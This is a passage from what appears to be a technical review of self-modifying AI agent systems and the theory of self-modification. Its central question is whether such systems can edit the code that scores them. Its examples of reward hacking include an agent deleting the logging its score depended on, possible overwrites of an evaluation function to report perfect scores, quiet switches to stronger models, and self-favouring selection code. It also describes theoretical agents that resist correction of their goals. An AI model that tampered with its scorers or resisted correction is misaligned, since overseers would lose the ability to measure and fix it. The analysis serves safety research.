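| Always the best | The parent | The highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | The parent | The latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

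With a frozen editor, the system gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot over the starting agent. Self-editing added another 11 and 10 points, so most of the improvement did not need an agent that edits itself. The comparison also favors the full system because its SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, against about $10,000 for the version with the frozen editor. Zhang and colleagues found that the frozen editor's gains tapered off early, so more money probably would not have closed the gap, but they did not test this.

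Removing the archive hurt performance more than freezing the editor. Without the archive, the system gained only three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. This version resembles STOP, where each new improver replaces the last whether or not it is better. The agents could edit themselves as freely as in the full system, and the tests were equally sound, but one bad edit harmed every later version built on it.

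### Does a coding test measure skill at self-modification?

Zhang and colleagues score agents on coding tasks and assume that the same score tracks the agents' ability to improve themselves. They argue that self-modification is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at changing other people's software should also get better at changing its own. They contrast this with STOP, where the tasks that determine the score need not resemble the work of improving an improver.

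The ablations partly support the argument. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent wrote every edit. This suggests that later agents broke their own code less often. But the figure was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, even though its agents edited themselves, so the choice of parents must matter too.

Improving an agent requires deciding what to change as well as changing it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 makes that decision and gives the parent agent a finished feature request. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent do its own diagnosis, but the published scores do not show whether it can.

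In the Polyglot run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered the agents while they edited themselves, but o3-mini powered them during the tests. When Zhang and colleagues later ran the best Polyglot agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that had written the edits, it scored 33.3%, barely above the first agent's 32.0%. If that score tracks skill at self-modification, self-editing should have brought little benefit, yet the full system finished ten points ahead of the frozen editor. Perhaps the agents improved in ways that Polyglot does not measure. Differences between runs could also explain part of the gap, though three runs of the full system gave similar results, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The paper gives no such figures for the frozen editor.

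The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by its descendants, grew out of the same doubt. Its main theoretical result, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, is that under certain assumptions, a system that knew exactly how productive each agent's line of descent would be could simulate a Gödel machine. Real systems have to estimate this from a limited number of tests. Darzi and colleagues describe one that keeps a probability distribution for each family of agents and samples from these to decide which to develop. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) mentions another system that merges changes from several branches of the family tree. These methods get more out of the test results but keep the tests outside the agent's reach.

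### What the agents could edit in practice

Zhang and colleagues define the agent's own code to exclude the archive and the choice of parents. But their ethics statement limits self-improvement to the agent's Python codebase "and evaluation harnesses", which, read literally, would let agents rewrite the programs that grade them.

The published edits show no sign of this. The edits that led to the best SWE-bench agent changed its main file, its editing tool, the file that manages model calls, and some unit tests for the agent itself. After one edit, the agent began to write up to three solutions to each problem, run the project's existing tests on them and submit the best. This is a kind of evaluation, but it helps the agent choose an answer and has no part in computing its benchmark score. The ethics statement may refer to code of this kind, or it may just be loosely worded.

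But a list of the agents' edits doesn't show what else they could have changed. In the public repository, Zhang and colleagues keep the outer loop's main script and the evaluation code for both benchmarks alongside the agent's main file. Anyone who reuses the system should check which of these files the agent can write to, and whether the loop scores children with its own untouched copy. The risk showed up in a side experiment on invented tool calls, where the score depended on logging inside the agent's own code and one agent removed the logging.

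The score was external but not fully hidden. Agents could not see the benchmark's private tests while solving tasks, but o1 received those tests and their results when it wrote its feature requests, so information about the answers could reach the next agent's code. The prompt asked o1 for general improvements, and Zhang and colleagues found no hard-coded solutions when they inspected the logs and edits. The transfer results are also evidence against large-scale memorization. Some later systems prevent test information from reaching the code this way. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), agents get no access to private tests or test results during the search, and Darzi and colleagues describe another system, AIDE², that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation.

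### Why keep the outer loop fixed?

The reason Zhang and colleagues give for fixing the loop is their limited computing budget, not safety, and they suggest that future versions let agents edit it. Scoring an edit to an agent takes a few dozen tasks, and 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Scoring an edit to the loop means running the edited loop to see how good its agents become. One full run took two weeks and $22,000, so trying 20 versions of the loop once each would cost $440,000, and one run per version would make it hard to tell a better loop from a lucky one.

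A fixed loop has other advantages. Because every agent faced the same rules, Zhang and colleagues could attribute a difference of 11 points to self-editing rather than to changes in the loop. A fixed loop also allows the search to continue when agents break themselves. Nearly half of the agents in the full SWE-bench run could no longer edit code, and the loop discarded them and carried on. If those agents had also been running the loop, a single bad edit could have ended the search. And if the scoring code and stored results really are out of reach, an agent cannot raise its score by changing them.

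The main drawback is that people's choices about the loop limit what the system can achieve. In the ablations, replacing the rule for choosing parents with a simpler one lowered the SWE-bench score by ten points. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a fixed loop may keep the system from speeding up its own progress. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that a fixed score leaves these systems exposed to benchmark saturation, biased judges and reward hacking. Saturation is already a practical concern, because it is hard to distinguish good agents from better ones on a test they rarely fail. Darzi and colleagues cite a 2026 system that scored 93.3% on Polyglot, where the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent scored 30.7%.

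In their discussion of safety, Zhang and colleagues ask how to make a system that rewrites itself keep any principles its designers build in. They suggest exploring, as one option, a part that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. Their outer loop already evaluates every agent, discards those that no longer work and limits the time of each run. But it would not stop an agent that works well and scores highly, because a high score makes that agent more likely to become a parent. To halt such an agent, the fixed part would need a second test that an agent could fail while doing well on the benchmark.

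## Letting the system edit its own improvement code: Gödel Agent and Hyperagents

Almost no part of Gödel Agent is fixed. A single running program solves tasks, measures its own results and rewrites itself, including the code that measures and rewrites. Hyperagents, a 2026 successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, also lets the system edit its improvement code, but its designers keep the scoring outside the code it can edit.

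### Gödel Agent's update rule

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, start from a simpler kind of system, in which a fixed learning algorithm I takes a policy π and its score r and returns a new policy:

π_{t+1} = I(π_t, r_t)

ADAS fits this pattern because its meta agent never changes. In Gödel Agent, the algorithm rewrites itself along with the policy:

(π_{t+1}, I_{t+1}) = I_t(π_t, I_t, r_t, g), with r_t = U(E, π_t)

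The symbols mean the following:

- π_t is the policy at step t, the code that solves the tasks.
- I_t is the improver at step t.
- E is the environment, for example a set of mathematics problems with their correct answers.
- U is the utility function, which runs the policy in the environment and returns the score r_t.
- g is the goal in words, such as solving the problems as accurately as possible.

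Only π and I appear on the left-hand side. The rule never updates U, so on paper the score is both fixed and external.

The score also measures only the policy. If an edit makes the improver worse at improving, r_t stays the same until the improver writes worse policies. STOP's meta-utility would show the damage sooner because it scores an improver by the programs it produces, but computing it takes many more runs.

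The improver starts out as two functions. In the first, a language model chooses a list of actions, and the second carries them out. Four actions are essential:

1. `self_inspect` reads the program's current code, both π and I.
2. `interact` calls U on the current policy and stores the result as r.
3. `self_update` replaces the policy, the improver or both with code the model has written.
4. `continue_improve` calls the improver again, so that the next decisions come from the new code.

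The model decides which actions to take and in what order. The algorithm doesn't require it to measure a change or undo one that lowered the score, and the run returns whatever policy is in place at the end. On their project page, Yin and colleagues describe a loop that keeps improvements and rolls back regressions, but the printed algorithm has no rollback step. The prompt advises the model to backtrack if a bug persists, but the model chooses whether to do so.

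### Replacing functions in a running program

STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine produce new program text and then run it. Gödel Agent changes the program that is already running, using a technique called monkey patching. In Python, a function's name is a label that the program can attach to a different function at any time:

```
agent_module.solver = new_solver
```

After this line, every call to `agent_module.solver` runs the new version. The file on disk can stay unchanged, so an auditor who compared the source files before and after a run could miss the edit.

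The technique is also why the improver calls itself instead of running in a loop. A running loop keeps executing its old code, but a new call looks up the function by name and gets the latest version.

### The score passes through editable code

The formula computes r_t outside the improver, but in the pseudocode, the function that carries out actions calls U and stores the result. The algorithm begins by reading all of the agent's code, "including the code in this algorithm", and `self_update` can overwrite any of it. An edit could therefore leave U intact and replace the call with a line that sets r to 1.0.

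The implementation gives the model even more freedom. Its prompt grants "full access to global variables, functions, and modules". According to the prompt, all the functions are in one module, `agent_module`, including `action_evaluate_on_task`, which measures the solver's performance. The prompt includes a request not to change any function's interface, meaning its inputs and the form of its output, but a function that ignored the answers and always returned a perfect score could satisfy that request.

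Yin and colleagues describe no safeguard for the evaluation function, such as a protected copy or a check that restores it after an edit. The released code may contain one, so anyone who reuses the system should check. In their ethics statement, they propose sandboxes and clear limits on edits for self-modifying agents, but they don't say which of these their own experiments used.

The researchers report no case of the agent tampering with its score. They took their main results from separate test questions, 800 for MGSM, after the search had finished. An agent that faked its score during the search would tend to do poorly on that test, provided that code the agent hadn't changed scored it.

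### Results with the model held constant

For each benchmark, Yin and colleagues ran six independent improvement cycles of up to 30 iterations. GPT-4o did the rewriting. The starting policy was a chain-of-thought prompt, an instruction to reason step by step. In the constrained version, the agent could use only GPT-3.5 to answer the questions, as in Meta Agent Search.

| Benchmark | Starting method | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent, GPT-3.5 only | Gödel Agent, unconstrained |
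|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 28.0% | 53.4% | 64.2% | 90.6% |
| DROP (F1) | 64.2 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| MMLU | 65.4% | 69.6% | 70.9% | 87.9% |
| GPQA | 29.2% | 34.6% | 34.9% | 55.7% |

With GPT-3.5, Gödel Agent beat Meta Agent Search by about eleven points on MGSM and by less than two on the other benchmarks. A full 30-step Gödel Agent process across the four benchmarks cost about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search.

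The eleven points are weak evidence that self-editing helps, though. Yin and colleagues took the Meta Agent Search figures from the ADAS paper, where a version of the search that started with an empty archive scored 67.5% on MGSM, higher than Gödel Agent. They also did not test Gödel Agent with a frozen improver. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, that comparison showed a gain of 10 or 11 points from self-editing.

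The Gödel Agent paper tests the hand-written tools that the system starts with. Removing the error handling lowered the MGSM score to 49.4%, and removing the step in which the model reasons before acting lowered it to 50.8%. Either change puts Gödel Agent behind Meta Agent Search, so people's design choices still mattered a great deal in a system meant to remove them. The prompt also suggests three techniques (debate between models, step-back abstraction and role assignment) that appear among the hand-designed baselines.

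The best MGSM policy asks GPT-3.5 for five step-by-step solutions, tells it to verify each step and give an integer, and returns the most common answer. A hand-designed method that also votes among several solutions scored only 28.2%, so voting alone cannot explain the gain. Much of it may come from the prompt's wording or from how answers are handled.

Gains in the final score also do not show whether any single edit addressed the failure that prompted it. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) raises this problem for STOP, ADAS, Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

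### What happened in 100 trials

Yin and colleagues ran the process 100 times on MGSM to see how reliable it was. The program terminated unexpectedly in 4% of the trials, performance dropped temporarily in 92%, and the final policy was worse than the first in 14%.

The terminations typically followed an edit that broke the recursive improvement code. An error handler catches ordinary crashes and passes the error message to the next step, but it cannot help once the code that runs the next step is broken. The Darwin Gödel Machine's separate outer loop avoids this problem.

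The 92% figure is less alarming than it looks, because a temporary dip is likely over 30 iterations even without a bad edit. A score near 50% on the 128 feedback questions has a standard error of about four points. But some edits were clearly bad. At the sixth iteration of one run, the policy was a program that used no language model. It extracted the numbers from a question, added them if the text contained "sum" or "total", checked for a few other English keywords, and otherwise answered zero. MGSM has questions in several languages, so this program almost certainly scored poorly.

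The 14% figure is the most serious of the three and the easiest to reduce. Gödel Agent lets the program being revised decide which policy to return. An outer loop could instead save the starting policy, compare it with the final one on fresh questions, and return the better of the two.

### Was calling a stronger model an improvement?

The unconstrained version scored 90.6% on MGSM. Yin and colleagues attribute its results mainly to the agent calling stronger models, such as GPT-4o, in some tasks without being told to.

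For a user who wants correct answers, this is an improvement. The prompt encouraged the agent to seek help from language models and gave it a function for doing so, and the score did not penalize using an expensive model. It was also not tampering, because this version did not limit which models the agent could use.

For a researcher comparing scaffolds, however, switching models makes the comparison unfair. The comparison with Meta Agent Search keeps GPT-3.5 as the answering model so that a higher score reflects a better scaffold. An agent that switches to GPT-4o can score higher without having a better scaffold, so the result is reward hacking relative to that aim. Yin and colleagues evidently saw the problem, since they added the constrained version for a fair comparison, but they still cite the unconstrained result as evidence of the framework's potential.

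Measuring how much the scaffold contributed to the 90.6% requires GPT-4o's score on the same questions with the starting prompt. An appendix describes 30 independent samples "using GPT-4o" with that prompt, which stayed near 30%. That is very close to GPT-3.5's 28.0%, so GPT-4o was probably not the model answering the questions, and the comparison is still missing.

A similar question came up with Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve its language-model method, Gödel Agent replaced it with a program that searches the possible combinations, and reached 100%. Yin and colleagues chose the game to evaluate the agent's reasoning, so although search is an excellent way to solve the puzzle, the final score reflects the search program's ability instead.

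A designer who wants to keep the model fixed has to enforce that outside the code the agent can edit. In the best constrained policy for MGSM, the model's name is a string in the solver, so the next edit could change it. The paper does not describe what would have blocked such a change. A utility with a cost term, like the one in the Self-Improving Coding Agent, would at least have lowered the agent's score for using a more expensive model.

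### Hyperagents: one program for both agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on a diagnosis prompt written for coding and on the assumption that coding scores reflect skill at self-modification. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this assumption fails outside coding, since getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at programming.

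They therefore combine two agents in one Python codebase. The task agent solves the tasks and the meta agent edits the codebase, including its own part of it. Together they form a hyperagent. Leaving out the outer loop, the difference from earlier systems comes down to who makes the edit and what guides it:

```
# Editor frozen, as in ADAS
child = first_agent.modify(parent, archive)

# Darwin Gödel Machine
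instruction = fixed_diagnosis(parent)
child = parent.modify(parent, instruction)

# Hyperagents
child = parent.modify(parent, archive)
```

The first hyperagent is deliberately minimal. Its task agent makes one model call and returns the response. Its meta agent has a shell, a file editor, the location of earlier results, the number of iterations left and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. Later edits have to add everything else, including a way to diagnose failures.

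The outer loop is close to the original. The main change is that the formula for choosing parents compares each agent's score with the average of the three best scores so far instead of a fixed 50%, so the standard for selection rises as the archive improves.

### Where Hyperagents draws the boundary

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues list what the system may and may not edit. It can edit the two agents' prompts, tools, memory, logs, error handling and control flow, the code that extracts answers from model output, and the number and arrangement of model calls and retries. The evaluator, the task data, the base model, the number of iterations and the time limit on each iteration are fixed. The rule for choosing parents is also fixed, except in one experiment.

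Agents can change how many model calls they make, so two agents with the same time limit may use very different amounts of computation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work compare agents using equal amounts of computation.

According to documentation of an earlier version of the code, hosted on Mintlify, the system protects the evaluator by undoing any changes to it. The meta agent can edit any file while it works, including those in the folder that holds the evaluation code. When it finishes, a script restores that folder to its original state, then saves the remaining edits.

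This leaves some gaps for a designer to check. The restoring script appears to be in the codebase that the meta agent may edit, and only the evaluation folder is restored. If an edited script carried over to the next generation, it could skip the restoration. According to another page on Mintlify, a second filter removes changes to the evaluation folder from saved edits, which may guard against this.

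The evaluation program also loads the task agent's code into its own Python process, so restoring files does not stop a running candidate from altering the evaluator in memory. The appendix lists the base model as fixed, but the task agent's documentation on Mintlify describes changing the model as one of the edits a meta agent could make. The same kind of edit changed the meaning of Gödel Agent's score.

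### Results

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and reported medians. On the full Polyglot coding benchmark, Hyperagents' score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine's rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Hyperagents did about as well at coding without a diagnosis step written for coding.

The more important tests used two other kinds of task, and each system worked on both together for 100 iterations. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In robotics, it writes a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk forward during the search, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible.

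| System | Paper review (test accuracy) | Robotics (test score) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unmodified | 0% | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized by people | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a frozen meta agent | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |

Zhang and colleagues explain that the starting agent scored 0% on paper review because it did not give its answers in the required format. Much of the rise to 71% came from fixing that, since random guesses between accept and reject would be right about half the time. A better measure of reviewing skill is the comparison with an existing AI reviewer written by people, which scored 63%.

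Hyperagents significantly outperformed the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine and both stripped-down versions, but its lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customized was not statistically significant. This suggests that an editable improver did roughly as well as human engineers who adapted the old system to each new task.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether what the meta agents had learned would carry over to a new task. They took hyperagents from the paper review and robotics runs, froze their meta agents and had them write task agents to grade solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. After 50 iterations, the best task agents scored 63%, while those written by the original meta agent scored 0%. The benefit came from the meta agent, since transferring it alone produced a gain of 62 points, compared with 10 points for transferring only the task agent.

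Here too, the starting agent failed because of its output format, so a meta agent could gain a lot just by fixing that. The advantage also shrank with time. When meta agents could keep editing themselves for 200 iterations, transferred hyperagents reached 64% and those that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their earlier learning gave the transferred agents a head start, but there is little evidence that it raised their eventual performance. Zhang and colleagues state that the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, and that progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations.

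Some of the head start may have come from tools the hyperagents wrote to track scores across generations and from a memory file they created for lessons from earlier attempts. In one case, a diagnostic of this kind showed that the system was accepting 99% of papers and getting only 49% of decisions right. After a correction, accuracy rose to 63%.

These tools also create a second set of records inside the editable code. The official archive stays outside that code, so a false entry in an agent's memory cannot directly change which agent becomes a parent, but it can still mislead the next meta agent about what worked.

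### Letting agents choose the parents

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let the system edit the rule for choosing parents, but kept the evaluator fixed. The system began by picking parents at random, and in each round the most recently archived agent supplied the selection code.

In all five runs, the agents soon replaced random choice with a version of the upper confidence bound, a standard method that adds a bonus to each agent's score. The bonus is larger for agents with few children, so they are less likely to be overlooked. Later versions added further bonuses and explored more when progress stalled.

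Averaged over paper review and robotics, the final test score was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with selection the agents could edit, and 0.532 with the hand-written rule. None of the differences was statistically significant. The agents seem able to rediscover sensible selection methods, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer theirs to a good fixed one. Zhang and colleagues suspect the agents' rules were too complicated and too sensitive to their settings.

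Editable selection code also lets an agent gain more descendants without scoring well. An agent could change the code to always select itself, and checks on the scoring code would not detect this. Zhang and colleagues do not report this happening, but giving the latest agent control of selection, whatever its score, makes it possible.

### The argument for editing everything

Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed meta agent limits a system to improvements its designers made possible. Adding a third agent to improve the meta agent, or a fourth to improve the third, only moves the limit up a level. They instead propose a system that can analyze, modify and evaluate itself. In principle, full self-reference would also let the system modify parent selection and evaluation, which they describe as a direction for future work.

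Hyperagents still keeps evaluation fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming it, and to keep runs comparable. The main experiments also kept the selection rule fixed so that any gains would reflect the editable meta agent. The paper notes that every real system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware or objective, and that Hyperagents moves the boundary outward without removing it.

The regress argument works well for the improver because the same fixed score can be used to test whether an edited improver produces better agents. It works less well for the score itself. If a system edits its own evaluator, something has to determine whether the new evaluator is better, and using the new evaluator for this would tend to favor evaluators that rated the system highly. Ultimately, the system needs a standard it cannot edit. For example, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* lets evaluators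 evolve, but each new one must first pass a check against known correct answers that does not depend on any evaluator.

### What each system can edit

The table compares the five systems on the parts that affect a score or its consequences. "Fixed" means the part lies outside the code the system is meant to revise. A running candidate may still be able to reach a fixed part, since some of these systems run candidates in the same process as the scorer.

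Limits on model use were the least protected overall. All the systems except STOP let an agent decide, within some outer limit, how many calls or attempts to use on a task.

| System | Scoring code | Test data and answers | Records | Time and model use | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Fixed | Fixed, and left out of the description shown to the model | No archive; the improver handles the scores itself | Fixed, after early versions let the improver delete the limits from its prompt | Editable |
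| ADAS | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed archive | Number of rounds fixed; each agent's design sets its model calls | Fixed; the loop archives every finished agent, and an unchanging meta agent reads the scores |
| Gödel Agent | Fixed in the formula, but the score passes through editable code; no safeguard described | Fixed in the formula; protection in the program not established | Held in the running program, which the agent can edit | At most 30 iterations; model calls editable, and in the unconstrained version the choice of model too | Editable; the agent decides whether to keep or undo a change |
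| Darwin Gödel Machine | Fixed, though stored in the same public repository as the agent | Fixed, but the model that proposes changes sees the private tests | Fixed archive | Time limit fixed; number of attempts editable | Fixed |
| Hyperagents | Fixed; the system undoes any edits | Fixed | Fixed archive, plus the agents' own editable notes | Time limits and number of iterations fixed; model calls and retries editable | Fixed in the main experiments, editable in one preliminary experiment |

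## Deciding whether the score itself may change

Suppose a scaffold answers 60% of its questions correctly, and a round of rewriting produces two new versions. Version A answers 66% correctly. Version B still answers 60% correctly, but it has edited the scoring code, which now reports 1.0 whatever the answers are. The system will choose B if it relies on the score each version reports, but A if it scores both with the old code.

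A fixed external score enforces the second rule. B cannot change the code that judges it, so it only ties with its parent.

Scoring versions with the old code is not enough protection if the system then adopts the winner's scoring code. Suppose a third version, C, answers 68% correctly and also changes the scoring code to report 1.0.

| Version | True accuracy | Score from its own scoring code | Score from the old scoring code |
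|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The old scoring code correctly ranks C first. But if C's scoring code replaces it in the next round, every new candidate will score 1.0, and selection can't separate good candidates from bad ones. With a fixed external score, C's better answers are kept and its scoring edit has no effect. A system that is allowed to change its own score needs some other way to account for the damage C would do later.

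### A proof instead of a fixed score

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) solves this problem in theory. A Gödel machine may rewrite its utility function only after proving that the new one is better according to the old one.

The machine runs a problem solver alongside a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, what is known about the environment, and the utility function u. A typical u is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

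u(make this rewrite now) > u(keep the current code and go on searching)

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later. If the axioms are consistent, accepting a rewrite that passes is therefore at least as good as waiting for another.

Version B fails this test because reporting 1.0 does not increase the reward that the old utility function counts. Version C also fails, because the proof has to cover the machine's whole remaining life and must therefore account for the bad rewrites that C's scoring code would let through. The machine could instead adopt C's better answers without the scoring edit. A change to the utility function might pass if it only computed the same values faster.

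The machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove, either because no proof exists or because it lacks the time and memory to find one. The guarantee also protects a bad utility function as firmly as a good one. Schmidhuber notes that in an environment where repeating a single pleasure-producing action earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

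Even this machine has parts that its programs cannot rewrite, such as the clock. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the reward depends on memory that only outside inputs can change. The machine needs a proof before it can change its utility function, and the hardware prevents it from changing the data that the function reads.

### Which agents keep their utility function?

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked what an agent would do if it could change its utility function at any time, without having to prove anything first. In one version of their model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and the utility function it will use from then on. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less.

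Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers it can type a command to set its utility to 1 forever. Whether it does so depends on how it values the future:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, even after changing its goal.
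- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts how the change will affect its later choices.

To put numbers on this, suppose the agent earns 0.66 per step while it pursues its original goal. After switching to the constant utility, it stops trying and earns only 0.10 per step by the original measure, starting with the next step. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, the three agents value the options as follows:

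| Agent | Keep the goal | Set utility to 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6.6 | 10.0 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 6.6 | 6.6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6.6 | 1.6 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general result for three kinds of agent. For a hedonistic agent, setting the utility to 1 is always optimal. An ignorant agent may damage itself because it does not distinguish a harmful self-modification from none. A realistic agent may still modify itself, but only in ways that leave its actions optimal under its original utility function.

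The result for realistic agents depends on strong assumptions. The agent's initial policy must be exactly optimal, and the agent must know what each self-modification would do. Its utility must not reward or punish self-modification as such, and a modification must not by itself change what the agent observes.

The theorem also covers only changes to the utility function, not changes to the information the function receives. Everitt and colleagues note that the chess agent could still alter the chess program to report a win. Many cases of tampering in scaffolds are of this second kind. For example, an edit that overwrites the accuracy before the program saves it falsifies the utility function's input without changing the function.

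Keeping the original utility function is not always desirable. If the designers find a mistake in it, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

### Why measurements give no such guarantee

Scaffold optimizers rely on measurements instead of proofs, and they are far from perfectly rational. Even with honest scoring, a measurement can be wrong. If A is six points better than its parent and each answers a separate set of 100 questions, A will still fail to score higher about one time in five.

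A measurement also covers only the candidate that the system ran, not its descendants. The old code's score of 0.68 for C is accurate, but it doesn't measure how C's scoring code would affect the next round. A system that adopts C on that basis makes the ignorant agent's mistake, while one that lets each candidate report its own score behaves like the hedonistic agent. To act like the realistic agent, a system would have to predict how each edit affects all later edits, and no system covered here can do that reliably.

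In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents that fall a little short of perfect rationality because they sometimes choose a suboptimal action, have slightly wrong values, model the world inaccurately or discount the future incorrectly. They show that self-modification can make such an agent's performance deteriorate exponentially and can gradually misalign an agent that began with the right goal.

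Schmidhuber's earlier learners relied on measurement. A procedure called the success-story algorithm occasionally undid any self-modifications that had not been followed by a lasting increase in the rate of reward. This removes many bad edits, but Schmidhuber acknowledges that it does not necessarily favor provably optimal ones.

The model of Everitt and colleagues contains a simpler solution. If only one utility function is available, the agent cannot change its goal. A fixed external score likewise prevents a scaffold from changing its goal, without requiring any proof or prediction.

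### The case for changing the score

A score that never changes can stop being useful. Once a scaffold solves 95 of 100 tasks, a better one can solve at most five more. Alex Iacob, first author on *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, argues in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) that a fixed test becomes "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past".

The clearest evidence for this comes from writing scientific papers, a task without a standard test. Iacob and colleagues evolved an agent to write papers, using an AI reviewer to score them. When they kept the same reviewer throughout, it eventually accepted all 75 of the papers used for scoring, so the score could no longer guide the search. That reviewer agreed with human accept-or-reject decisions only 78% of the time, so its approval didn't prove that a paper was good.

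The evidence from coding is weaker because the differences are only two or three tasks. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the system with an evolving code reviewer passed 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), against 21 (75.0%) for one without it. On Polyglot, the figures were 119 and 116 of 166 tasks (71.7% and 69.9%).

A score may also fail to measure skill at self-improvement, which is why the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges agents partly by their descendants. Iacob and colleagues do the same, pooling the results of an agent and all its descendants when they choose parents. If an agent passes 30 of 60 tests and its descendants pass 90 of 120, its value as a parent is 120/180, or 0.67, rather than 0.50. This fixes part of the problem without changing any tests, so it supports using results better rather than letting the system edit the scoring code.

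Finally, a fixed score ties all progress to one objective, and some work has no good objective yet. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that self-improving systems usually assume a reliable metric is already available. Their system develops its metric along with the agent's skills, using known correct answers as a check.

These are good reasons to replace a score at some point, but people can do that by stopping the run and choosing a better test. Letting the system replace the score needs a further argument, such as that people cannot keep up. The University of Cambridge blog post *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) takes that view and recommends improving evaluation automatically as the system becomes more capable.

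### When does self-modification level off?

A score that stops rising does not necessarily mean that the system has stopped improving. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, set out the mathematics for an agent that repeatedly revises its work. If quality cannot exceed 1 and starts at V₀, and round t adds a gain of η_t, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

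A system that starts at 0.60 has only 0.40 left to gain, so it can improve by 0.01 or more in at most 40 rounds. If it improves in every round, the gains must eventually shrink toward zero.

This is true of any score with a maximum, however fast the system is improving. Suppose each rewrite halves the number of errors. Accuracy goes from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, so the gains shrink from 0.20 to 0.10 and 0.05 even though each rewrite is as effective as the last. Steady gains can continue forever only on a measure with no maximum, such as the difficulty of the hardest problem solved, if the difficulty scale has no upper limit.

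Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues mainly study limits on the system itself. They argue that revision levels off unless the set of changes the agent can reach keeps growing. Even then, it may level off because the gains may shrink.

They then apply this to a scaffold around a frozen model. They assume that rewriting the scaffold can make new changes possible. For example, an agent might write a tool that runs tests in isolation, then use it in later rounds to check patches it could not check before. They also assume that the frozen model puts an upper limit on what any scaffold can achieve. Together, these assumptions imply that progress from self-modification must eventually level off, but may be uneven or even speed up before then.

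That ceiling is hard to determine. Scaffolds can hand work to ordinary programs, as Gödel Agent did when it solved Game of 24 by search, so a frozen model's ceiling may be far above its current performance. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore recommend that safety audits track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model. Current safety frameworks mostly schedule new assessments around training, so they could miss a scaffold that rewrites itself between assessments.

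Their data do not settle whether the theory explains real systems. On 55 real software problems, the average gain per round of revision fell from 0.156 to 0.029 with Claude Sonnet and from 0.097 to 0.033 with the weaker Claude Haiku. But the average included tasks the agent had already solved, which could add no further gain, and the remaining tasks were harder. The amount of code changed also declined over 401 AI-assisted programming sessions, but it declined in much the same way over 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so the decline need not come from a limit specific to AI agents.

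They proposed a more direct experiment but did not run it. It would hold the model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. If only the last one keeps reaching new tasks during a run, that would support the theory. The experiment would also need a fixed external score, because if the test changed during the run, scores could rise because of that change.

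### Improving without a score

Another response to the problems of a fixed score is to remove it from the search. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* describes ELITE, a system that chooses edits by reading code instead of testing how well each version solves tasks. One round works as follows:

1. The base model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier edits, then proposes seven improvements.
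2. The system builds each improvement separately, starting from the same parent.
3. Fixed Python scripts reject any version that does not compile, cannot load its tools or changes files outside the permitted area.
4. The model compares the remaining versions, reads the full code of the most promising ones and writes a new agent that combines compatible parts.
5. A stricter set of scripts checks that the new agent can call its tools and complete a few simple runs. If it passes, it replaces the parent.

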